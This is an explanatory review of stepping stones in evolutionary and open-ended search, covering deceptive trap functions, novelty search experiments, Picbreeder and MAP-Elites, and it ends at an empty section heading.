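# Stepping stones in open-ended search: why discoveries that do not raise the score can matter later

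## What a stepping stone is, and how a score can hide one

In computer science, a search is a procedure that looks for a good candidate among far more possibilities than anyone could check one by one. Candidates may be strings of symbols, robot control programs, molecules or wing designs. Most search procedures alternate between variation, which makes new candidates by altering old ones, and selection, which determines which candidates to alter next. Biological evolution works this way too. Taylor (2019), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, divides an evolutionary process into three steps: generating a body or behaviour from a genetic description, evaluating the result, and reproducing, with variation, whatever passes. The argument over stepping stones is about the evaluation step.

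A search usually compares candidates by a score, a number it tries to raise. Engineers call this number the objective, and biologists call it fitness. Greedy search always builds on the best-scoring candidate so far and discards the rest. This works well when a chain of small improvements leads from the starting point to the best solution. If the chain ends early, greedy search gets stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere.

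A stepping stone is an intermediate find from which a later, better one can be reached, whatever its own score. Some stepping stones score well, but the contested ones score badly or no better than what the search already has. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, give the example of a precursor to wings that appears while an algorithm is selecting for some measure of performance. Because the precursor does not improve performance yet, the algorithm discards it and loses whatever wings might have led to. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, give a more practical example. A simulated two-legged walker falls over on every early attempt, so a score for walking cannot reflect that its legs have begun to swing better.

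A candidate's lineage is the chain of ancestors that led to it. According to the stepping-stone argument, the lineages of many large improvements include finds that looked useless or worse when they appeared. If that is right, a search should keep an archive, a store of past candidates that it can return to and build on.

### Deception

Besides overlooking useful candidates, a score can sometimes lead a search away from the best solution, even as the score improves. This is called deception. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates it with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling directly outward achieves nothing, and the way to get free is to push the fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck.

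"Deceptive" has had narrower and wider meanings. Under Goldberg's original 1987 definition, which concerned algorithms that splice together pieces of two parents, a problem is deceptive if combining the small pieces does not lead to the best solution. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley applied the word to any problem in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. That definition is convenient but a little circular, because deception can hardly explain a failure if the failure is the reason we call the problem deceptive. In the middle sense, a problem is deceptive if improvements in the score lead the search away from the objective. This sense has the advantage that one can check it from the scores themselves.

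Researchers already disagreed in the early 1990s about how much deception matters in practice. Lehman and Stanley recount that Grefenstette and a group around Mitchell argued that the field overemphasized it, while Whitley concluded that only problems with some degree of deception are challenging. Others attributed the difficulty of search to rugged landscapes, where neighbouring candidates have very different scores, or flat ones, where the score gives no direction.

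### A worked example

A clear case of deception is a scoring rule for strings of n bits in which the string of all 1s scores n and every other string scores n − 1 minus its number of 1s. *Multiobjective hBOA, Clustering, and Scalability* uses the five-bit version as a test problem, calls it a trap function, and credits it to Ackley (1987) and to Deb and Goldberg (1991).

With five bits, 11111 is the best string, with a score of 5, and 00000 is second best, with a score of 4. Strings with one 1 score 3, those with two score 2, those with three score 1, and those with four, such as 11110, score 0. Every change that brings a string closer to 11111 therefore lowers its score by one point, except the last change, which raises it from 0 to 5.

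A greedy search that changes one bit at a time turns 1s into 0s, because each change gains a point, until it reaches all zeros. It stays there because any change would add a 1 and lose a point. The search avoids this only if it starts at the goal or, when it always takes the best available change, at one of the n strings with a single 0. Those are 6 of the 32 possible starting strings for n = 5, but only 21 of 1,048,576 for n = 20.

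Now suppose the search has an archive with one cell for each possible count of 1s, from 0 to n. In each round, the search picks a parent uniformly at random from the filled cells, flips one randomly chosen bit, and stores the child if its cell is empty. If the cell is already filled, the two strings have the same score, so it doesn't matter which one stays. The search starts from all zeros, the worst possible place.

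The filled cells always run without a gap from 0 up to some highest count k, so there are k + 1 of them. To make progress, the search has to draw the string with k 1s, which happens with probability 1/(k + 1), and then flip one of its n − k zeros, which happens with probability (n − k)/n. The chance of filling a new cell in a given round is the product of the two,

(n − k) / [n(k + 1)],

and the expected wait is the reciprocal, n(k + 1)/(n − k) changes. For five bits the waits are as follows.

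| Highest count of 1s in the archive | Chance that the next change fills a new cell | Expected number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 5/5 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 × 4/5 = 2/5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10 | 10 |
| 4 | 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25 | 25 |

They add up to 43.5. For the general formula, sum the waits from k = 0 to k = n − 1 and write j for n − k, the number of zeros left. Then k + 1 equals n + 1 − j, and the total is n times the sum of (n + 1 − j)/j for j from 1 to n. Each term is (n + 1)/j − 1. With Hₙ standing for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the expected number of changes is therefore

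n[(n + 1)Hₙ − n].

For n = 20 this gives about 1,111, of which the last step alone takes 400.

Blind sampling, which draws whole strings at random and ignores everything it has seen, is a natural baseline for the archive. It needs 2ⁿ tries on average for n bits, which is 32 for five bits and 1,048,576 for twenty. The archive is slower than blind sampling at five bits and still marginally slower at six (66.9 tries against 64), but it is faster at seven (about 96 against 128) and more than 900 times faster at twenty. Most of the archive's effort goes to candidates that lead nowhere new, and that overhead is worthwhile only when the space is too large to search by random guessing.

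Allowing larger changes does not rescue greedy search here. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (Weise, Wu and colleagues, 2020) discusses the standard version, which flips each of the n bits independently with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well. From all zeros, the only change that helps is flipping every bit at once, which takes an expected number of steps on the order of nⁿ. For twenty bits that is about 10²⁶ steps, far more than random guessing would need.

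The same paper describes a remedy that stores no past candidates. It keeps one current string and a table of how often each score has come up, and it accepts a new string if the new score has been no more common than the current one. In experiments on the trap function, the time grew roughly as n² ln n, the same order as the archive's. The method is slower on the easy problem in which the score is simply the number of 1s. The ordinary search needs on the order of n ln n tries on that problem, and the rule of Weise and colleagues was slower by a factor that grew in proportion to n. The rule uses scores only to check whether they are equal, so it gains nothing when a higher score means a string is closer to the solution.

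### What counts as different

The archive did well because its cells separated strings by their number of 1s, which happens to be the quantity that has to change. A search's behaviour description is the set of features that determine whether two candidates count as different in kind, and a poor choice of features can remove the benefit entirely.

Suppose the archive has just two cells, one for strings that begin with 0 and one for strings that begin with 1, and each cell keeps only its best scorer. Starting from 00000, the search soon fills the second cell with 10000, which scores 3. A next step toward the goal, such as 11000, scores only 2 and belongs in the same cell, so the archive discards it. The first cell likewise keeps 00000 over 01000. No string with two 1s survives, so with three or more bits this archive never reaches the goal. The archive keeps some diversity, but a stepping stone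 still has to outscore the string it is meant to replace.

Bossek and Sudholt (2023) generalize the good case in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*. They prove that an archive with one cell per count of 1s, and with mutation that can flip several bits at once, finds the best string in expected time of order n² log n for any score that depends only on the count, including trap functions. They acknowledge that this result depends on how well the cells match the problem, and that the proof no longer holds if the meanings of 0 and 1 are swapped at selected positions. For example, if ten of twenty bits are swapped, the goal and the trap each contain ten 1s, so they share a cell. The neighboring cells then keep the strings closest to the trap, and an archive limited to single-bit changes fails outright.

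Coarse cells can also slow the search. Bossek and Sudholt find that making each cell two counts wide raises the upper bound on the time to fill the archive from order n² log n to order n³, and each further unit of width adds another factor of n. They show that these bounds are tight even on the easy problem of counting 1s, because the string kept in a cell can be the one furthest from the next cell.

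*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) separates the effect of storing many candidates from the effect of limiting which ones compete. It compares two algorithms that store the same number of candidates and make changes in the same way. In MAP-Elites, the archive method, a new candidate competes only with the occupant of its own cell, while in the other algorithm it can replace the worst candidate in the whole population. One test problem is set cover, where the task is to cover m elements using sets from a given collection with the lowest total weight. MAP-Elites gets within a factor of ln m + 1 of the minimum weight in polynomial expected time. On some instances, the other algorithm needs exponential time even to get within a factor of 2ᵐ⁺¹/m, an extremely loose standard. Since the algorithms are otherwise the same, the benefit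 comes from the restricted competition, though these instances are worst cases constructed for a proof and don't show how often ordinary problems behave this way.

Real tasks do not come with the right features already defined. Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, note that the pattern of foot contacts works well for telling walking gaits apart, but good features for a robot that handles objects are much harder to name. They instead let a neural network learn the features from sensor data during the search. However, the network first learns to tell apart the early, mostly poor candidates, and it may later place new ones in a small region of the feature space, where they look alike and stepping stones are lost. To counter this, Coiffard and colleagues periodically delete 95% of the archive at random,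 always keeping the best scorer, and train the network to place candidates with similar scores close together.

### Three kinds of find that do not raise the score

"Did not improve the score" covers several different situations, and they call for different amounts of help from an archive.

A neutral find leaves the score unchanged. A greedy search that accepts ties can drift through neutral finds without an archive, and this sometimes helps. *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation* (2019) reports simulations of RNA enzymes in which populations drifted for up to 1,000 generations before being selected for a new function. Average fitness did not rise during the drift, but the populations adapted to the new function faster afterwards. Drift can also be very slow. If every string except the goal had the same score in the twenty-bit problem, a search that started from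 all zeros and flipped one random bit at a time would need over a million flips on average. The archive sorted by count would still need 1,111, because it fills its cells without regard to the score.

A harmful find lowers the score. All the intermediate strings in the trap function are harmful when the search starts from all zeros, and greedy search rejects them by design. There is evidence that such finds can matter in evolving populations. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) compared populations of self-replicating computer programs with and without a ban on harmful mutations, and the unrestricted populations reached higher fitness. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, simulated evolving RNA molecules and found that some initially harmful mutations became beneficial while still spreading through the population.

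The remaining kind of stepping stone is useful for something other than the objective. In *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion*, Szappanos, Fritzemeier and colleagues (2016) tried to get the bacterium *E. coli* to live on ethylene glycol, which it normally cannot use. They found no cells that could do so among about 100 billion ordinary ones. They then tested a strain in which they had increased the activity of a single gene, a change that lets the bacterium grow on a related chemical, propylene glycol. Roughly one cell in 50 million of that strain could grow on ethylene glycol. Growth on ethylene glycol also requires a second gene to become more active, so the first change alone would not have raised a score based on that growth. Natural selection would still have favoured the first change in an environment where the bacterium could feed on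 propylene glycol.

Szappanos and colleagues present this as an alternative to the neutral route, since every step is useful in some environment. Their computer model of the bacterium's metabolism suggests that this route has limits. In 40% of 538 pairs of chemical reactions that are beneficial together, one reaction was also useful alone in some other environment, but many of those pairs served the same few purposes. Of the 118 new environments that required two added reactions, the bacterium could reach only 8.5% through steps that were each useful. The researchers think this figure is probably too low because the catalogue of known reactions is incomplete.

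The same discovery can belong to different kinds depending on the score and when it is applied. It is therefore hard to say that a lineage "went through a worse ancestor" without naming the score.

### Search without a fixed end

The search in the string problem ends when it reaches a known goal. Biological evolution has no such stopping point, and apparently neither does technology. Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end. In 2008, Lehman and Stanley used a minimal definition, the continual production of novel forms, and acknowledged that most of the field also wanted the new forms to be adaptive.

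Newness alone does not make a process open-ended, since even a television showing static keeps producing new images. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore require the output to be both novel and learnable for an observer who tries to predict what comes next. It is novel if, however much the observer has learned by a given moment, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if having seen more of the past makes any later item easier to predict. Static stops being novel once the observer knows its statistics. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary channels is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts essentially the same definition. By this definition, an archive of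 n + 1 cells is not open-ended, because it runs out of new kinds of string once every cell is full.

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from examples like these. One group would drop the objective and reward candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, as novelty search does. Another would keep the best candidate of each kind and compare scores only within a kind, as MAP-Elites does. The third would keep the objective and improve the search, for instance by restarting from new places or occasionally accepting a worse candidate. Trap functions cannot settle the matter, because researchers design them to defeat greedy search. The three groups disagree about less artificial cases: whether successful lineages pass through worse ancestors, whether keeping an archive works better than devoting the same computation to the best candidate, whether anyone can recognise a useful stepping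 stone before it leads to an improvement, and whether any of this applies to human science and technology.

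## The case for searching without an objective

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley reached the most radical of the three conclusions, proposing to leave the objective out of selection altogether. They give their reason in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011): "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves."

A score normally measures how close a candidate is to the goal. Anyone who selects by score assumes that each step toward the goal resembles it more than the last. Lehman and Stanley consider this a fallacy and cite John Stuart Mill, who warned in the 1840s against assuming that the conditions of a phenomenon resemble the phenomenon. Flatworms are among our ancestors, for example, but breeding the flatworms that seem most human would be a poor way to produce humans.

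Assuming that the candidates closest to the goal are the best ones to keep may do little harm when the goal is modest, since the starting candidates are already fairly close. The early precursors of a more remote goal have less in common with it, so closeness is a less useful guide to which of them to keep. On this view, ambitious problems are normally deceptive, and trap functions are an unusually clear example.

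By 2011, researchers had many remedies for deception, including keeping populations diverse, occasionally accepting lower scores, adding second objectives, and training candidates on a series of graded tasks. Lehman and Stanley argue that most of these methods still follow the misleading score. Graded tasks avoid that problem, but they require the designer to know the stepping stones in advance, which nobody does for an ambitious goal.

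Their alternative is to use novelty as a stand-in for a behaviour's value as a stepping stone. Nobody can tell which unfamiliar behaviours will lead to useful ones, so the search rewards all of them. It rewards the two-legged walker that keeps falling over for each new way of falling. Once the walker has used up the easy ways to fall, it can only do something new by staying upright a little longer and eventually taking some steps.

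The case for searching without an objective includes a narrow claim and a broad one. The narrow claim is that a search can sometimes reach a goal sooner by ignoring it. The broad claim is that search involves a trade-off: people can steer it toward a specific, fairly modest goal, or let it turn up many interesting things that nobody specified, but perhaps they can't steer it to their most ambitious goals at all. Stanley and Lehman later applied the broad claim to human institutions in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. The experiments with mazes and walking robots bear on the narrow claim, and a picture-breeding website called Picbreeder bears on the broad one.

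### How novelty search works

Novelty search works with almost any evolutionary algorithm because it changes only the number used for selection. Lehman and Stanley used it with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks. NEAT starts with very small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections.

The experimenter first chooses a behaviour description, written as a list of numbers, and a way to measure the distance between two such lists. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by the two coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. The search then repeats the following steps.

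1. Run each new candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours among the current population and the archive. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15.
3. Compute the candidate's novelty, which is its average distance to those k neighbours.
4. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, add the candidate to the archive permanently.
5. Check whether the candidate meets the goal, and stop if it does.
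6. Otherwise, breed the next candidates from the most novel ones.

With μ₁ to μₖ standing for the nearest neighbours of candidate x, the novelty score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

Suppose k is 3 and the distance is the squared distance between stopping places, as in the maze experiments. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its three nearest neighbours has a novelty of (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. One that stops 5, 6 and 7 units away has a novelty of (25 + 36 + 49)/3, or about 36.7. The archive threshold in the maze experiments started at 6, so only the second robot would enter the archive. If two more robots then stop one unit from where the second robot stopped, a later robot that stops exactly there has a novelty of (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.7. There is now almost no reward for going there, and the archive keeps the reward low even after the population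 has moved on.

The goal appears only in step 5 and does not influence which candidates reproduce. Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty is not an objective, even though it is a number the search tries to raise. They say an objective, as their field uses the word, describes a region of the search space where the experimenter wants the search to go. Novelty favours no fixed region, and the same behaviour scores lower each time it recurs. That distinction seems fair, although the experimenter can still influence the search a good deal through the behaviour description.

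### The maze and walking experiments

In the 2011 maze experiments, a neural network steered a simulated robot from a start to a goal within a fixed time. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared choosing parents by novelty, by fitness and by random scores, with all other NEAT settings the same. Fitness was higher when the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal was shorter.

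The experiments used two mazes with dead ends that pointed toward the goal. In the medium maze, the robot had to travel partway along a winding route before it scored better than it would in a dead end. In the hard maze, the search had to pass through areas of much lower fitness. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations (trials of one robot) per run.

The second task was the two-legged walker, a three-dimensional simulation with six controllable joint movements. Its network received only two inputs, indicating whether each foot was touching the ground. Each trial ended after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot fell. Fitness was the squared distance travelled, and the behaviour description was the robot's position at one-second intervals. Each method had 50 runs.

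| Result | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: average evaluations | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze: runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Walker: average distance | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not tested |
| Walker: longest distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | not tested |

In the hard maze, fitness-based search did no better than random selection, succeeding three times (four, according to a later passage in the same paper). Novelty search needed an average of 35,109 evaluations when it succeeded. It also evolved smaller networks. In the medium maze, successful networks had about 25 connections under novelty search and about 67 under fitness-based search.

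Because only the selection rule differed, these results are good evidence that the score was the obstacle and that NEAT could solve the problem. They are weaker evidence about objectives in general, since Lehman and Stanley designed the maze to be deceptive for this score. Measuring distance along the corridors instead of through the walls would have stopped the score from drawing the search into dead ends. But that measurement requires knowing the route, which nobody would know in a harder problem.

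The walker is a less artificial test, and the advantage there was smaller. Novelty search produced walkers that travelled 40% further on average than those from fitness-based search, with a lot of variation between runs. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on gaits that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating, oscillating gait. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the novelty measure used the robot's position at every second and fitness used only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley argue that fitness could not have used the extra information without favouring a particular style of walking. They also left out aids that were common at the time, such as enforcing symmetry between the legs, so the baseline was not the best objective-driven walker available.

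To test whether the maze result depended on a hand-picked maze, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes and ran each method ten times on each, evolving small programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than fitness or random selection, and it benefited more from additional generations. But all three methods got worse as the route to the goal became longer, and few mazes with a shortest route above 80 steps could be solved reliably by any of them. Lehman and Stanley take this as tentative support for their broad claim, since even novelty search could not reach a sufficiently remote goal on demand, but it also means that dropping the objective did not remove the difficulty.

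#### The choice of behaviour description

*Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that novelty search depends on the beliefs of whoever defines behaviour, because that definition determines what the search explores and what kind of diversity it achieves. In a maze, describing behaviour by where the agent stops is very helpful. A search that covers the reachable places will eventually reach the goal, and it is not rewarded for finding different routes to the same corner.

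Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of behaviour description mattered in the hard maze. When they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, the search took 117,107 evaluations on average. That was about three times as many as with exact positions, but still far better than searching by fitness. When they described behaviour by the fitness value alone, the search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This description treats two robots at opposite ends of the maze as the same if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can overlook a stepping stone because another robot has already reached a dead end at the same distance.

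As with the two-cell archive for bit strings, the description needs to distinguish stepping stones from dead ends. The experimenter needs some idea of which differences matter, but does not need to know the route.

### Picbreeder

The broad claim concerns searches with no overall goal. The best-documented example is Picbreeder, a website opened in August 2007 where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network generated each picture by taking each point's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning a colour or shade of grey for that point. The site also used the NEAT algorithm.

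On the Picbreeder website, users saw 15 pictures, picked the ones they liked, and received a new set bred from those (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). They could repeat this as many times as they wanted and then publish a picture. Anyone else could "branch" it by breeding from a copy, while the original stayed on the site. The published pictures formed an archive, and users chose which pictures to breed from by taste instead of by a score.

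By August 2010, about 500 registered users and an unknown number of anonymous ones had published over 7,500 pictures, 88.1% of them branched from earlier ones. The average picture took about 151 generations of breeding, about 20 in its own session and the rest in earlier ones. Users had produced recognisable faces, animals, cars and landscapes, which is rare for this kind of system. Randomly generated networks of similar complexity produced structured patterns but nothing recognisable.

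The site stored complete lineages, so researchers could trace how the striking pictures had evolved. One of the best known, the Skull, took 74 generations, and its ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published ancestors of one car looked like a face, an eye and a frog. Lehman and Stanley report that even fairly close ancestors of the complex images usually didn't resemble the final object, and that users had kept them for some other appeal. Users who set out to breed a particular kind of picture were often frustrated.

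User ratings offer a rough check on whether popular pictures were the ones worth keeping. About a tenth of the pictures were in the top-rated category. Secretan and colleagues found that a top-rated picture had 0.37 top-rated children on average, against 0.09 for pictures overall. Each branched picture has one parent, so about 37% of the top-rated pictures had a top-rated parent. A site that kept only its top-rated pictures would have lost the parents of most of the rest. Popularity did help predict which pictures would have top-rated children, but perhaps less than the fourfold difference suggests. About four times as many users branched a top-rated picture (1.09 on average, against 0.27), which could account for the whole advantage.

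Picbreeder's users had no common goal, but at every step a person selected a picture they found promising, and some users had goals of their own. Earle and colleagues tried to separate these factors by replacing the users with AI models that can interpret images. They kept the original site's arrangement and gave the models no objective. In their judgement, the human collection was still more evocative and diverse, and people took larger steps between published pictures. Removing the objective was evidently not enough to reproduce what the users had achieved.

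### When the pictures became targets

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether Picbreeder's algorithm, which had reached the Skull, could find such pictures when they were set as targets. They ran automated searches for six published pictures, using the site's own software but replacing the human user with a score for similarity to the target. They also enlarged the population from 15 to 150 and ran 20 searches per target, each for up to 30,000 generations.

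| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it | Average generations when reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

The networks that did reach a target were also larger than the originals. Those that reached the Crescent averaged about 26 connections, compared with 7 in the original.

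The effort involved makes the failures more striking. The Skull's lineage required at most 74 × 15, or 1,110, pictures, while each failed run tried 4.5 million. That comparison favors Picbreeder, though, because Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull afterwards from thousands of published pictures, and any other striking image would have served just as well. A fairer measure of Picbreeder's effort is the number of pictures all its users looked at. Secretan and colleagues count more than 140,000 generations across the site, or about 2.1 million pictures at 15 per generation. This is still less than half of what one automated run tried, and it produced the whole collection rather than a single chosen picture.

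#### The similarity measure

An obvious suspicion is that the score was a poor one. It compared the brightness of every pixel in a 128 × 128 image, as well as the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For a candidate value c and a target value t, the difference was

d(c, t) = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|).

The error was the average of these differences, and fitness was 1 minus the square of the error. A run succeeded if its fitness exceeded 0.75. Woolley and Stanley equate this threshold with an average mismatch of 5.75%, but that figure follows from 1 minus the error, without the square. With the square, a uniform mismatch of up to 13.9% would pass. If they used the squared formula, the test was more lenient than they describe, which makes the failures more notable.

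They checked that the score could guide a search. When they supplied the correct network structure for the Simple target and evolved only its five connection weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations. However, this was the easiest target, so success on it is weak evidence that the score could guide a search to the Skull.

Woolley and Stanley's main reply is that a better similarity measure would make matters worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and a more accurate measure would penalise them more. The fault would then lie in rewarding resemblance at all. This is persuasive for any measure of how alike two pictures look, but it doesn't rule out a score based on something else, such as symmetry, which they name as the kind of early feature that later pictures build on. To use such a score, though, someone would have to know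 beforehand that symmetry was the feature to reward.

Changing the search method mattered more. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reproduce the Skull by gradient descent. This is the standard training method in machine learning, and it calculates how to adjust every connection at once to reduce the error. The trained network produced the same image as the original but was organised very differently inside. Earle and colleagues similarly say that evolution toward a single target fails on these pictures, that adding a quality-diversity method helps, and that gradient descent works well if the network's structure is fixed in advance.

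The 2011 result therefore shows only that one evolutionary algorithm, guided by visual resemblance, could not recreate pictures it had produced under human selection. It does not show that the Skull is unreachable for anyone who aims at it. Woolley and Stanley also did not show that a search without an objective would find the Skull again. They remark that even a person who tried to breed it from scratch would find this virtually impossible. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) draws a milder lesson from the experiment, that objective-based search used on its own may miss opportunities.

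### The exhaustive-search objection

Picbreeder's users could recognise a promising picture, but novelty search involves no such judgement. Critics have argued that it amounts to trying everything until something works. An exhaustive search also reaches the goal eventually, but it takes too much computation to be useful for large problems.

Lehman and Stanley's first answer is that there are far fewer behaviours than genomes. A genome is the full description of a candidate, such as all the connections and weights of its network. Many different networks drive a robot into the same corner, and novelty search stops rewarding that corner after a few visits. Walls and the laws of physics limit the possible behaviours further. Novelty search therefore spreads out over a much smaller set than an exhaustive search, which would go through the genomes one by one.

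The search also tends to find simple behaviours before complex ones, because NEAT begins with small networks and adds structure later. A robot that crashes into the nearest wall soon stops being novel, so the search has to find one that avoids walls, and then one that gets through doorways. Useful skills can accumulate this way without any reward for reaching the goal.

The maze results fit this account, since random selection solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. Lehman and Stanley also tried describing behaviour by 200 positions along the robot's path, using 400 numbers instead of two. This allows far more distinct behaviours, but the search did not take significantly longer. They attribute this to the order in which NEAT produces behaviours, since chaotic paths generally need complicated networks and so appear late.

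In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration* (2014), Velez and Clune tested whether skills accumulate. They took 50 robots that novelty search had evolved to solve the hard maze and put them in a larger, unfamiliar one. The robots explored significantly more of it than robots with random networks, including random networks with the same number of neurons. Velez and Clune then continued evolution with novelty search toward 14 goal locations. Starting from the experienced robots was significantly faster than starting from random ones for 10 of the 14. The advantage shrank with time, and three of the four goals without a significant speedup were among the most distant.

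The experienced robots did about as well as robots evolved for fitness in the original maze. Velez and Clune take this as further evidence against the objection, because nobody regards fitness-based evolution as random. They needed 306 fitness runs to obtain 50 successful robots, so they compared novelty search only with the minority of fitness runs that escaped the dead ends. These results all come from mazes, where avoiding walls is useful almost everywhere.

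Novelty search fails when new behaviours are easy to produce and lead nowhere. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could keep reaching new places in the empty space outside without learning to navigate. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search in 2. They expect similar trouble in tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like a wall limits what a candidate can do.

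The second part depends on the underlying algorithm, because the novelty formula doesn't favour simple behaviours. An algorithm that began with large, complicated networks could produce erratic behaviours from the start. This may matter less in mazes than it seems. Lehman and Stanley cite a 2009 replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret that started from networks with random structures, and novelty alone still solved the maze fastest.

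Mouret also found that combining novelty with fitness gave more exact solutions. Lehman and Stanley accept the underlying limitation, which is that once novelty search has found a robot that walks, it does not select for better walking unless that also counts as new. They suggest using novelty to find approximate solutions and an objective to refine them, or rewarding novelty and fitness together.

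## The case for keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search does little to refine what it finds, so the second group of researchers wants a search to use variety to keep unpromising candidates and the score to improve them. Their family of algorithms is called quality diversity.

In the common framework that *Quality Diversity* (2016) set out for these algorithms, the experimenter divides the space of possible behaviours into niches, and the algorithm looks for the best-scoring candidate in each one. Every niche counts equally, even those where the best candidate scores poorly. Older methods that add some diversity to an ordinary search still rank all candidates on one scale, so they concentrate on the regions where scores are already high.

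Lehman and Stanley (2011) likened ranking very different candidates on one scale to racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers, a comparison recounted in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015). The race would eliminate all the bacteria without showing which bacterium was fastest. Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search with local competition, rewards each candidate for being novel and for outscoring the 15 candidates that behave most like it.

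The resulting collection can be useful in itself. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) mentions walking robots that recover from damage within minutes by trying gaits from a collection computed beforehand. Supporters also claim that searching for the best of every kind often finds a better overall solution than searching only for the single best one, because the collection contains stepping stones to it.

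### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, is the simplest and most widely used version. Suppose an engineer wants fast robots of many shapes.

1. The engineer chooses a score, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight.
2. The engineer divides each feature into intervals. Ten intervals of height and ten of weight make a grid of 100 cells.
3. The algorithm generates some random robots, measures them, and puts each in the cell for its height and weight. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the faster one.
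4. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the robot stored there.
5. It measures the copy's speed, height and weight, which determine where the copy belongs.
6. If that cell is empty, the copy goes in. If the cell is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant only if it is faster.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until it runs out of time or computation.

The archive in the bit-string example followed the same procedure, with the number of 1s as its only feature.

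A tall, heavy robot that manages 0.2 metres per second stays in the archive even if small, light robots reach 2 metres per second, because the two never compete. It also has as many offspring on average as the fastest robot, since step 4 ignores speed. This search takes many trials, because once all 100 cells are full, the fastest robot is the parent in only one of every 100. Gaier (2020) notes in *Accelerating Evolutionary Design Exploration with Predictive and Generative Models* that one collection of gaits for a six-legged robot took 20 million simulated trials.

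Mouret and Clune tested whether keeping the best of every kind also produces a better overall winner. They evolved neural networks to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right sides of an eight-pixel artificial retina. The score was the percentage of correct answers over all 256 possible inputs. Two features defined a network's kind: its total connection cost and its modularity, meaning how far it divides into separate clusters. They ran each method 20 times with the same number of evaluations.

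MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling or novelty search with local competition. Its best network was also significantly better than the best from the ordinary algorithm, which selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune attribute this to deception in the retina task. However, the ordinary algorithm was a fairly weak baseline because it did nothing to preserve diversity, and they described their data as preliminary.

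### Goal switching

Searching many cells together could work better than searching them one at a time because a slightly altered copy of one cell's champion may belong in a different cell and beat the champion there. *AI-GAs* (2019) calls this goal switching. When a cell is stuck at a local optimum, its search can then continue from a candidate that evolved under different competition.

In the retina experiment, most champions had parents from the same region of the grid, and none of those that Mouret and Clune sampled had a parent from more than halfway across. But when they traced the full ancestry of four randomly chosen champions, they found that a series of short moves had often carried the lineage through many regions.

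#### Innovation Engines

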